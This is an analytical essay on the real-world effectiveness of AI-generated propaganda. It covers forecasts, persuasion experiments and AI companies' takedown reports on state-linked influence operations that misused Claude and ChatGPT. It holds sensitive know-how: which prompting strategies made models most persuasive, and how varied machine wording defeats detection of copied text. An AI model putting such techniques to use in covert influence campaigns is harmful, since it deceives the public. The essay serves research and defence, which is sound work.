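# How effective is AI-generated propaganda? The evidence and what it means for military influence operations

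## The 2023 forecast and the ways to measure effect

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience thinks, says or does. Governments, political parties and firms that sell the service all run such operations. Operators commonly use personas, which are invented online identities presented as real people, and websites that pose as independent news outlets. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), for instance, posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and messaged members of both communities directly. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition. Like this one, it covers true statements as well as lies.

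A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes new text on request. In an influence operation, it can do work that people used to do by hand, such as writing posts in a persona's voice, drafting articles for a fake news site or answering replies. AI-generated propaganda is a broader term that covers text, images, audio or video that an AI model wholly or partly produces for an influence operation. Using a model does not provide followers or a receptive public, so there is more than one answer to whether such propaganda works.

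### Five meanings of "effective"

People who call a campaign effective may mean only that it was cheap to produce. They may mean that platforms showed its content to many people (reach, which researchers usually count in views), or that many people liked, replied to or shared it (engagement). A stronger claim is that the campaign changed beliefs. Researchers measure this as a persuasion effect, which is the difference, in percentage points, between how many people agree with a claim among those who saw a message and those who did not. If 35% of an article's readers agree with its claim, against 25% of similar people who never saw it, the persuasion effect is 10 points. The strongest claim is that the campaign changed what people did, or what a whole public was talking about.

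A campaign can do well on one of these measures and fail completely on the next. Ben Nimmo, a longtime investigator of influence operations, described an example to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. Between 2014 and 2019, a Russian operation called Secondary Infektion put hundreds of pieces of content on hundreds of platforms, and apparently no real person saw any of it. A language model could have cut the operation's costs without gaining it any readers.

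Engagement is also a poor guide to belief. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate proxies for influence. They cite work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who compared Twitter users who had interacted with IRA accounts with users who had not. Bail's team found no substantial effect on the users' political opinions in late 2017, or on how Democrats and Republicans felt about each other. Takedown reports, in which a company describes an operation it found and removed from its service, can provide counts of views and shares, but they rarely include the comparison group needed to measure persuasion.

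Operators' claims about their own impact are even less reliable. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the IRA claimed that it had already interfered, but by Nimmo's account it had run perhaps 100 Instagram accounts, all of which were gone by the time it made the claim. Intelligence agencies also have a history of exaggerating the impact of their operations for bureaucratic gain.

Effects on behaviour are occasionally easy to see. In 2016 the IRA used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have happened otherwise. Effects on public debate are harder to isolate. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who followed 11 invented stories that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had planted about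 luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story contained a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", that hardly anyone had used alongside Zelenskyy's name before, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts on X that contained both. Those posts made up close to zero of all conversation about Zelenskyy on the platform in the weeks before a story appeared, and about 8% on average in the week after.

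That is a large share of the discussion, but a keyword count includes people who mock a story as well as people who believe it. Linvill and Warren do not claim that the campaign changed anyone's mind, and the figure does not isolate AI's contribution. They argue that the campaign aimed to influence what people discussed, because policymakers may mistake that for what people think. An operation with that aim could succeed without persuading anyone.

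### The Breakout Scale

Persuasion is hard to measure in a live campaign, so investigators often measure how far the campaign's content spreads. Nimmo devised a six-category scale for this in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* describes it. The lower categories depend on whether the content stays on one platform and whether it stays in one community.

Suppose operators plant a false story about contaminated army rations in a Facebook group. While the story stays within that community on Facebook, the operation is in Category One. It moves to Category Two if the same community shares the story on other platforms, or if other communities on Facebook pick it up. Once the story has spread across several platforms and several communities, the operation is in Category Three. In Category Four, the story leaves social media and mainstream news outlets amplify it. In Category Five, a celebrity,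 a political candidate or another prominent person amplifies it. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or another concrete action, such as the army cancelling the supplier's contract, or if it includes a call for violence.

Investigators can apply the scale on the day they find a campaign, using posts that others can check, and they can use it to compare campaigns. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to gauge impact "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted". But the scale rates spread and does not measure persuasion. If a newspaper repeats an operation's story, the operation is still rated Category Four even if no reader believes it. Category Six comes closest to measuring real-world effects, but it covers both results the operation caused, such as a cancelled contract, and calls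 for violence that the operators wrote, whether or not anybody acted on them.

The Breakout Scale can also rate an operation too low. An operation that wins the trust of forty well-placed people in one online forum may never rise above Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this argument about campaigns that do not need wide exposure. One of its examples is a network of fake personas that a hired operation ran for clients, which Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, reported in April 2025. Anthropic thought operations like this, which work by building relationships and joining communities, call for new measures alongside the Breakout Scale.

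### What the 2023 report predicted

In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues published a forecast of how language models would affect influence operations. The six authors came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the AI developer OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Their report drew on a two-day workshop they held in October 2021 with 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy, and on months of later research. They warn that it does not represent a consensus of the participants, and they acknowledge a possible bias because several of them worked for AI developers. They covered only text, partly because researchers had studied fake images and video more, and partly because readers seemed less able to recognise machine-written text.

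They sorted their predictions under three headings that disinformation researchers already used: the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread.

On actors, they expected a larger and more varied set of propagandists, because the price of entry would fall. Goldstein and colleagues back this with a simple calculation. Say that a person can write *h* posts in an hour or review *r* machine-written ones, and that a fraction *p* of the machine's posts are good enough to use. When the model costs almost nothing to run, each usable post costs less with the machine than without it as long as

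*r* / *h* > 1 / *p*

If one generated post in five is usable, using a model saves time once a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is easy with tweet-length text. This calculation leaves out a post's effect on its readers, so it supports only a claim about production. The 2023 forecast also predicted that hired firms would matter more. Firms that automated their writing would gain an edge over competitors, and a marketing company with legitimate clients would probably get access to a model even if its developer tried to keep propagandists out.

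The 2023 forecast made three predictions about behaviour. Campaigns would grow, since writers would no longer be the bottleneck. Existing tactics would become cheaper, including testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others. And new tactics would appear, because a model can compose a fresh reply almost instantly. For example, a persona could hold long one-on-one conversations with its targets, or a website could show each visitor an article written for that person's age and background. The forecast left open whether such tailoring would be worthwhile, since that depends on how much more a tailored article persuades than a good general one, which it had no measurement of. It cited a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly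 less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others, but reply rates measure engagement rather than persuasion.

The 2023 paper predicted that the content of propaganda would become more credible and persuasive. Propagandists often write for a country whose language and habits they know imperfectly, and a misused idiom can expose them. A model could correct such mistakes, and an early experiment with GPT-3 propaganda gave some reason to think the text would also persuade. The paper also predicted that propaganda would become harder to discover. Investigators had caught many networks because the accounts posted identical text, and a model can word the same point differently every time. One example in the paper is a fake news site run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which was exposed after its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another. If propaganda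 does become harder to discover, its effect will be harder to measure, because the campaigns that investigators find will tend to be the clumsier ones.

### Four places to interrupt a campaign

The 2023 forecast then lists four things a propagandist needs to use a language model successfully. Defenders can intervene at each one, but each proposed defence has a weakness.

| Stage | What the propagandist needs | An example of a defence | Its weakness |
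|---|---|---|---|
| Model construction | A model that writes realistic text | Developers build models whose output is easier to detect | Propagandists can switch to other models |
| Model access | Reliable use of such a model | AI companies tighten the rules on who may use their models and how | Models already open to the public stay available |
| Dissemination | Accounts and websites to spread the text | Platforms require proof that a real person is posting | Determined operators can often cheat the tests |
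| Belief formation | An audience open to the message | Institutions teach media literacy | People may come to distrust accurate content too |

Goldstein and colleagues judged such proposals by whether they were technically possible, whether institutions could realistically adopt them, what harm they might do and how much they would help. None did well on all four. The chain is also useful for thinking about effect, because better text is of little use to a propagandist who cannot get past the third stage, where Secondary Infektion failed.

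The 2023 forecast listed five "critical unknowns" that would determine how far propagandists adopted the technology. One was which new abilities, such as long persuasive argument, might emerge from research with other aims. The others were whether a model adapted for propaganda would do better than a general one, how heavily governments and companies would invest, whether norms would form against using models for propaganda, and when easy tools for generating text would reach the public. Fake profile photographs offered a precedent for the last of these. They became common in influence operations once websites offered AI-generated faces to anyone with an internet connection, and the authors doubted that propagandists would have used them as much otherwise.

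All of this was a forecast. The authors ran no experiment and measured no campaign, and they describe their task as "inherently speculative". They were highly confident in only one judgment, that language models would be useful for influence operations, which concerns what propagandists would find worth using. One question they left for later research was whether the real impact of influence operations, with or without AI, matches the attention they receive.

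More recent writing distinguishes just as sharply between producing propaganda and persuading people with it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, also offers a forecast, that AI will mainly help actors with few resources by making production and monitoring easier, while durable change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 report, returned to the subject in October 2026, by which time Iranian state propagandists were using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

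## Does AI-written propaganda change minds?

One author of the 2023 forecast, Josh Goldstein of CSET, also worked with four Stanford researchers on an experiment that tested whether AI-written propaganda persuades people. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, showed Americans real propaganda articles and AI-written articles on the same subjects, then asked whether they agreed with the main claim. The survey dates from December 2021 and the model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now long obsolete. The study still matters because few experiments have used real covert propaganda as a yardstick. (Another is *Generative propaganda*, a survey experiment with articles from DCWeekly, a site in a state-backed campaign.)

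### An experiment with real propaganda

Goldstein's team started with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words. Journalists or researchers had traced each one to a covert campaign from Iran or Russia, probably with state backing. For each article, the team gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original stating its main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to imitate. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each subject, 18 in all. The researchers discarded drafts only if they were much too long or too short.

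They then summed up each original in one sentence, its thesis. One thesis was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians rather than terrorists. Another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Several were false or debatable. The final sample was 8,221 US adults. Each rated four of the theses without reading anything about them, as a control, then read articles on the other two subjects and rated those theses. The team had preregistered the study, meaning they had filed their plan in advance.

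Without reading an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with a thesis. That rose to 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. The human text therefore raised agreement by 23.0 points and the AI text by 19.1 points, about 83% as much. The effects were fairly similar across political parties, demographic groups and news habits.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested some ways a propagandist could improve the model's output. Two of the 18 articles never made the intended claim, so the researchers recalculated the result without them. They also had GPT-3 write new articles from a better prompt, for which they corrected typos and grammatical errors in the example propaganda and stated the thesis in their own words, as a fluent English speaker could. Finally, they used the edited prompt and selected the best-performing of three articles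 on each subject.

| What respondents read | Agreed with the thesis | Persuasion effect | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 100% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 83% |
| GPT-3, without the two off-topic articles | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 96% |
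| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 123% |

Either dropping the off-topic articles or editing the prompt made the gap between AI and human text statistically insignificant. The last row of the table is much weaker evidence. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in a newsletter review also titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, points out that the result is circular, because testing several articles and throwing away the low scorers has to raise the average. Some of a winner's lead is also luck, since three equally good articles will get slightly different scores from different readers. A fairer test would show the winning articles to new readers and let the human propagandists choose their best of three as well.

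### What agreement in a survey means

Stafford admires how the team ran the study and is 90% sure he would get the same result if he repeated it, but he questions whether the result shows persuasion. People in the control condition had read nothing, while the others had just read an article making a claim and were then asked whether they agreed with it. Someone with no strong view might reasonably go along with a claim they had just read. Psychologists call this a demand effect, meaning that people give the answer the situation seems to invite.

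A demand effect would presumably raise the scores of human and AI articles alike, so the 3.9-point gap between them should remain, but the 83% figure would be too high. If 10 points of each effect came from respondents who were just going along with the article, the real effects would be 13.0 and 9.1 points, and GPT-3's text would have had only 70% of the effect of the originals.

The survey also removed most of the obstacles that propaganda faces online. The researchers gave respondents an article to read and excluded those who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. Respondents answered immediately, before anyone could contradict what they had read. Stafford calls professed agreement "a very superficial measure" and asks whether these people would bet on their new belief or change their vote because of it.

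Many respondents probably also had little prior opinion to overcome. In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), Goldstein said the study covered foreign policy issues that people may not know much about and may not have made up their minds on. He thought AI propaganda might do less to change someone's preferred candidate in a two-party election, though his co-author Michael Tomz noted that small effects can still decide a close race. Later evidence suggests that AI can change candidate preferences, at least in conversation. According to King's College London, Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that short AI conversations significantly shifted preferences in US, Canadian and Polish elections, more than video advertisements typically do in surveys.

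The 2024 paper suggests that its estimates may be a lower bound on how persuasive language models can be relative to human propagandists, because newer models should write better and a real campaign could show people many articles making the same point. The first reason has some support. A synthesis of 24 publications, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, found that people in more recent studies rate AI-written misinformation as more accurate and credible. But neither reason addresses whether anyone outside a survey would read the articles. The 19.1-point estimate may therefore understate the effect AI text can have on an attentive reader and greatly overstate its effect on the public.

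### From articles to conversations

In a follow-up policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues called for research on newer models, interactive dialogue and how AI compares with expert human writers. Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute has since led several large studies of this kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the average after the conversation with that of a control group.

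Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages moved readers by only about 7 points, even though the models were years newer than GPT-3. That number is not directly comparable with the 19.1 points from the propaganda experiment, because it measures a shift in an average score rather than in the share of people who agree. Still, the choice of issues probably explains some of the difference, as British adults are more likely to have opinions about British politics than Americans are about sanctions on Syria.

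The 2025 experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive:

- **Facts.** Telling a model to pack its case with facts and evidence worked better than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy on trial. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model with the bare instruction to be persuasive.
- **Tailoring.** Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1 point. The 2023 forecast had left open whether tailored propaganda would be worth the trouble, and this suggests that it adds little.
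- **Size.** Ten times more computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

Propagandists can do some of this extra work themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and used it to pick each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

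The most persuasive set-ups also produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, raters judged 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up its facts. The number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy, which helps propagandists who don't care whether their claims are true.

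*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

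Much of this advantage came from volume. The AI wrote replies of 294 words on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. AI conversations contained about 37 checkable claims each. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, that number fell to about 12, and the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This limits covert personas, because an account that answers in under a second with 300 words of statistics does not look like a person, and slowing it down to pass as one gives up the advantage. Even then, the AI is as persuasive as a coached champion debater, at a fraction of the price.

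These effects shrink with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In September 2026 the team recontacted people from the contest with human persuaders, most of them about ten months after they had taken part. Among those who answered, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

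The follow-ups partly answer Stafford's objection about demand effects. People who had agreed just to oblige a researcher would be unlikely to do so again months later, so at least part of the effect was persuasion. The 11 points that disappeared may reflect people who were persuaded and later changed back, people who were never persuaded, or both.

### Opinions and actions

An influence operation may aim to change what people do more than what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of farm pigs, and were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A signature counted only if the participant went to a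 separate page and entered a name and email address.

Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus payment, or about 8 pence, to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 points more likely to leave money they had raised with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity. The effect on a similar choice in the second experiment was 6.1 points.

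Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed the most opinions also won the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. For each, they calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

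Those correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few data points, and they could have missed a moderate relationship. Other results from the same experiments make the finding more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the techniques. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did.

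This fits an argument that Stafford takes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who thinks the historical cases of effective propaganda are wildly exaggerated. Mercier argues that what looks like conversion is mostly people voicing beliefs they already held and coordinating around them. An operation can do damage that way. The IRA filled both sides of a street in Houston by getting people who already cared to turn up, without needing to change anyone's view of Islam.

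The experiments do not show that AI could get people to do anything so demanding. Signing a petition takes a minute, and most of these petitions came from established charities rather than a disguised foreign government. The effects on behaviour may not last either. When AI was compared with professional canvassers, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A short-lived effect is still enough for some purposes, since a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest.

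### A willing conversation and a passing post

In almost all of these studies, researchers paid participants to engage with the messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that outside a survey, people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. In their two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements, whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI. They estimated that, including the cost of getting voters to engage, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But they judged conventional methods much easier to scale, because a campaign can buy millions of advertising views but cannot easily buy millions of conversations.

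Reach also varies far more than persuasiveness. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. For example, a message that persuades 8% of the people who see it would change 800 minds if 10,000 people saw it, while one that persuades only 2% would change 20,000 if a million people saw it.

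Ordinary propaganda posts also lack most of what made the conversations work. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The model could answer each doubt as it came up, and nobody else was there to argue back. Someone scrolling through a feed may give a post a few seconds and take in one claim, perhaps with a hostile reply just below it. If it takes dozens of claims to move people, a single post is unlikely to do much. AI also doesn't make people more interested in political news. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that most people will go on consuming relatively little of it.

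A persona that strikes up private conversations comes closer to the conditions of the experiments, but it has to find strangers who will keep talking, and their willingness may depend on what they believe about it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. People found a contact less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy if its stated aim was to persuade rather than inform, and also if it came from a chatbot rather than a person. Both features lowered trust in the organisation behind it. A covert operation conceals its aim and its use of AI, so it may avoid these effects unless someone exposes it.

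## What happened to AI-made propaganda in real campaigns

Experiments show the message directly to participants, but real campaigns have to find an audience, and most of the AI-assisted campaigns that AI companies have exposed found a very small one. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, covered two campaigns from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by an Israeli company called STOIC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*, none rose above Category Two on the six-category Breakout Scale, and none drew much interaction from real people. Some operators had AI write replies to their own posts to make it look as if people were reading them.

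The models have improved greatly since then, but the usual result has changed little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations run by governments, state media, hired firms and political movements. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement.

### A fake newsroom and a real radio station

Two of Anthropic's cases show that the volume of text matters little. In the first, a French advertising agency called LKM Company used Claude to fill about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from genuine news stories, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more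 than 250 other fake accounts posted comments.

Anthropic found little observable engagement and no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts, so it rated the operation Category Two. The operators were also careless with automation. On one day in September 2025, their sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. According to the 2023 forecast, language models would remove this kind of clue.

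In the second operation, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce pro-Russian and anti-French material for daily broadcast on the radio station Radio Lengo Songo. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the material. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which employees to fire.

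Investigators at the project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had created and funded the station in 2017, so the operation did not have to win it over. The pickup by local outlets is therefore better evidence of breakout than the broadcasts, and the rating does not measure how many people listened. Still, Anthropic found that the widest authentic reach across its cases came where state media distributed the content. But one post that Claude had written for a Telegram channel of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova got only about 2,000 views.

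### Operations that reached newspapers and politicians

OpenAI has since reported operations with higher ratings. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America, which the company called Dark Clark, and an Iranian campaign called Bogus Bylines. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five and the Iranian one Category Four, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

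Dark Clark's rating is based largely on a chain of events that NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI had not previously seen an operation with such wide reach.

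AI played only a small part in this, and the Peruvian hoax could have worked without a language model. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. They also ran a fake think tank, but Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what it published was original research by Latin American employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

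The campaign's AI-assisted fakes had some visible effect. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied this, which shows that officials had noticed the rumour. But officials may deny a rumour that few people have heard, and the denial can itself spread the story.

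AI mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some of the placements were also easy to get. The American site Daily Kos, for example, carried one persona's posts in a community section where anyone can publish without review.

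Two earlier cases had a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign called Trolling Stone that defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten engagements, but regional news outlets published some of its articles. Another campaign, No Bell, placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a University of Bergen doctorate. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed.

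| Operation | How it spread its content | Evidence of an audience | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM network | About 70 fake news sites and linked X accounts | Little observable engagement | Category Two |
| Trolling Stone | Fake Facebook news pages, regional Argentine outlets | A few hundred followers per page | Low Category Four |
| No Bell | Fake Facebook news pages, African news sites | About 3,000 followers on its largest page | Low Category Four |
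| Radio Lengo Songo | FM radio, Telegram, local outlets | Daily broadcasts and local pickup | Category Four |
| Bogus Bylines | About a dozen small and midsize outlets | Few reactions, though some outlets had large followings | Category Four |
| Dark Clark | Fake think tank, forged audio, a hoax on schools | Official denials and a politician's response | Category Five |

The operations rated Category Four or higher reached that level through outlets or institutions that already had an audience. A high rating does not mean a large number of people paid attention, because a single placement on a news site can raise an obscure campaign's rating by two categories.

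### One prompt, six tweets

An accidental comparison in OpenAI's February report gives some idea of how much the audience matters. It comes from Fish Food, a campaign linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of the operators had ChatGPT write seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar.

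The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference, since the same model had written all the tweets in one go.

That is probably right, but follower counts do not explain the whole gap. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views, or three to four times as many per follower. Reposts, X's recommendation system, the wording of the tweets or luck could account for the rest. OpenAI checked the follower counts in January 2026, not on the day of each tweet. Since a model wrote every tweet in the batch, the comparison cannot show whether human-written tweets would have done better.

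The experiments on AI-written articles suggest that human propagandists would not have done much better. In Goldstein and colleagues' survey, the original propaganda was about 1.2 times as persuasive as GPT-3's version. If the same ratio applied to tweet views, replacing the model with a human propagandist would have added about 11 views for the smaller account, while posting the tweet from the larger account would have added about 150,000.

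This arithmetic counts every view equally, which overstates the larger account's influence. A view means that a tweet appeared on a screen, and the user may have scrolled past without reading it. Many followers of a large account that posts pro-Russian material presumably agree with it already. The 2,600-fold gap therefore measures opportunities to persuade, and the gap in minds changed could be far smaller.

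Fish Food's operators used ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The services included paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify content. Their most ambitious proposal, for a project in Africa, had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, and no mainstream outlet that amplified the campaign's content. It placed Fish Food at the top of Category Three.

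### How far to trust the companies' finding

AI companies can report only the operations they catch, and they see only the work that passes through their own models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own systems, where no American company could monitor them.

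OpenAI looked for the campaign online and found almost no audience. The videos it identified on one YouTube channel had at most four views each. But the user's report said that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI may have seen only what remained.

Early intervention could also make AI propaganda look weaker than it is. Anthropic says it disrupted the LKM network before the network could build an audience, but this only partly explains the network's small readership. Most of the fake accounts appeared in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The network therefore had at least four months and thousands of articles to attract readers, but it attracted very few.

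Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't see what happens to an operation after it goes live. Its investigators then depend on public posts, other companies' data and press reports. These sources are reasonably good for counting reactions to a tweet but poor for measuring anything that happens in private. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. That campaign could have done serious harm without any public views, and in the experiments, conversation was the more persuasive format.

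The companies' choice of cases may have the opposite effect. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel operations, so the typical one it caught was probably less impressive. Nobody knows how undetected operations compare. They may have more skilled operators, or they may just be too small to attract attention. Being caught also doesn't always end a campaign. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after the company exposed it the year before, this time with videos made using other companies' AI tools.

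Both companies also sell the models that propagandists misuse, so it suits them to find that the misuse achieved little. In one case, OpenAI rated a campaign against itself. The campaign spread false claims on X that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, and OpenAI gave it the lowest rating, Category One. That rating may well be correct, but an outside investigator would have been better placed to give it. But a company that wanted only to reassure people probably would not have given Dark Clark a Category Five.

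The operators' own claims about their impact are also unreliable. Dark Clark's staff took credit for events they had not caused. An Istanbul company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. Its dashboards showed millions of views for a senior official's account, but the platform also let users set how many artificial views a target should receive.

The finding of low engagement is therefore well supported for networks of new accounts and websites that publish in bulk to attract readers. There is much less evidence about operations that work through private messages or existing media.

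### A propaganda site before and after AI

Two studies from Clemson University use data from outside the AI companies, and academic researchers have no product to defend. The first concerns DCWeekly, a website that BBC journalists and Clemson's Media Forensics Hub exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. Its operators started using AI when the site was already running, so the researchers could compare the site before and after the change.

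Morgan Wack and colleagues examined nearly 23,000 of the site's articles in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site doubled its output after adopting AI. In the accompanying survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This agrees with Goldstein and colleagues' results and extends them to a case where real propagandists decided how to use the model and which articles to publish.

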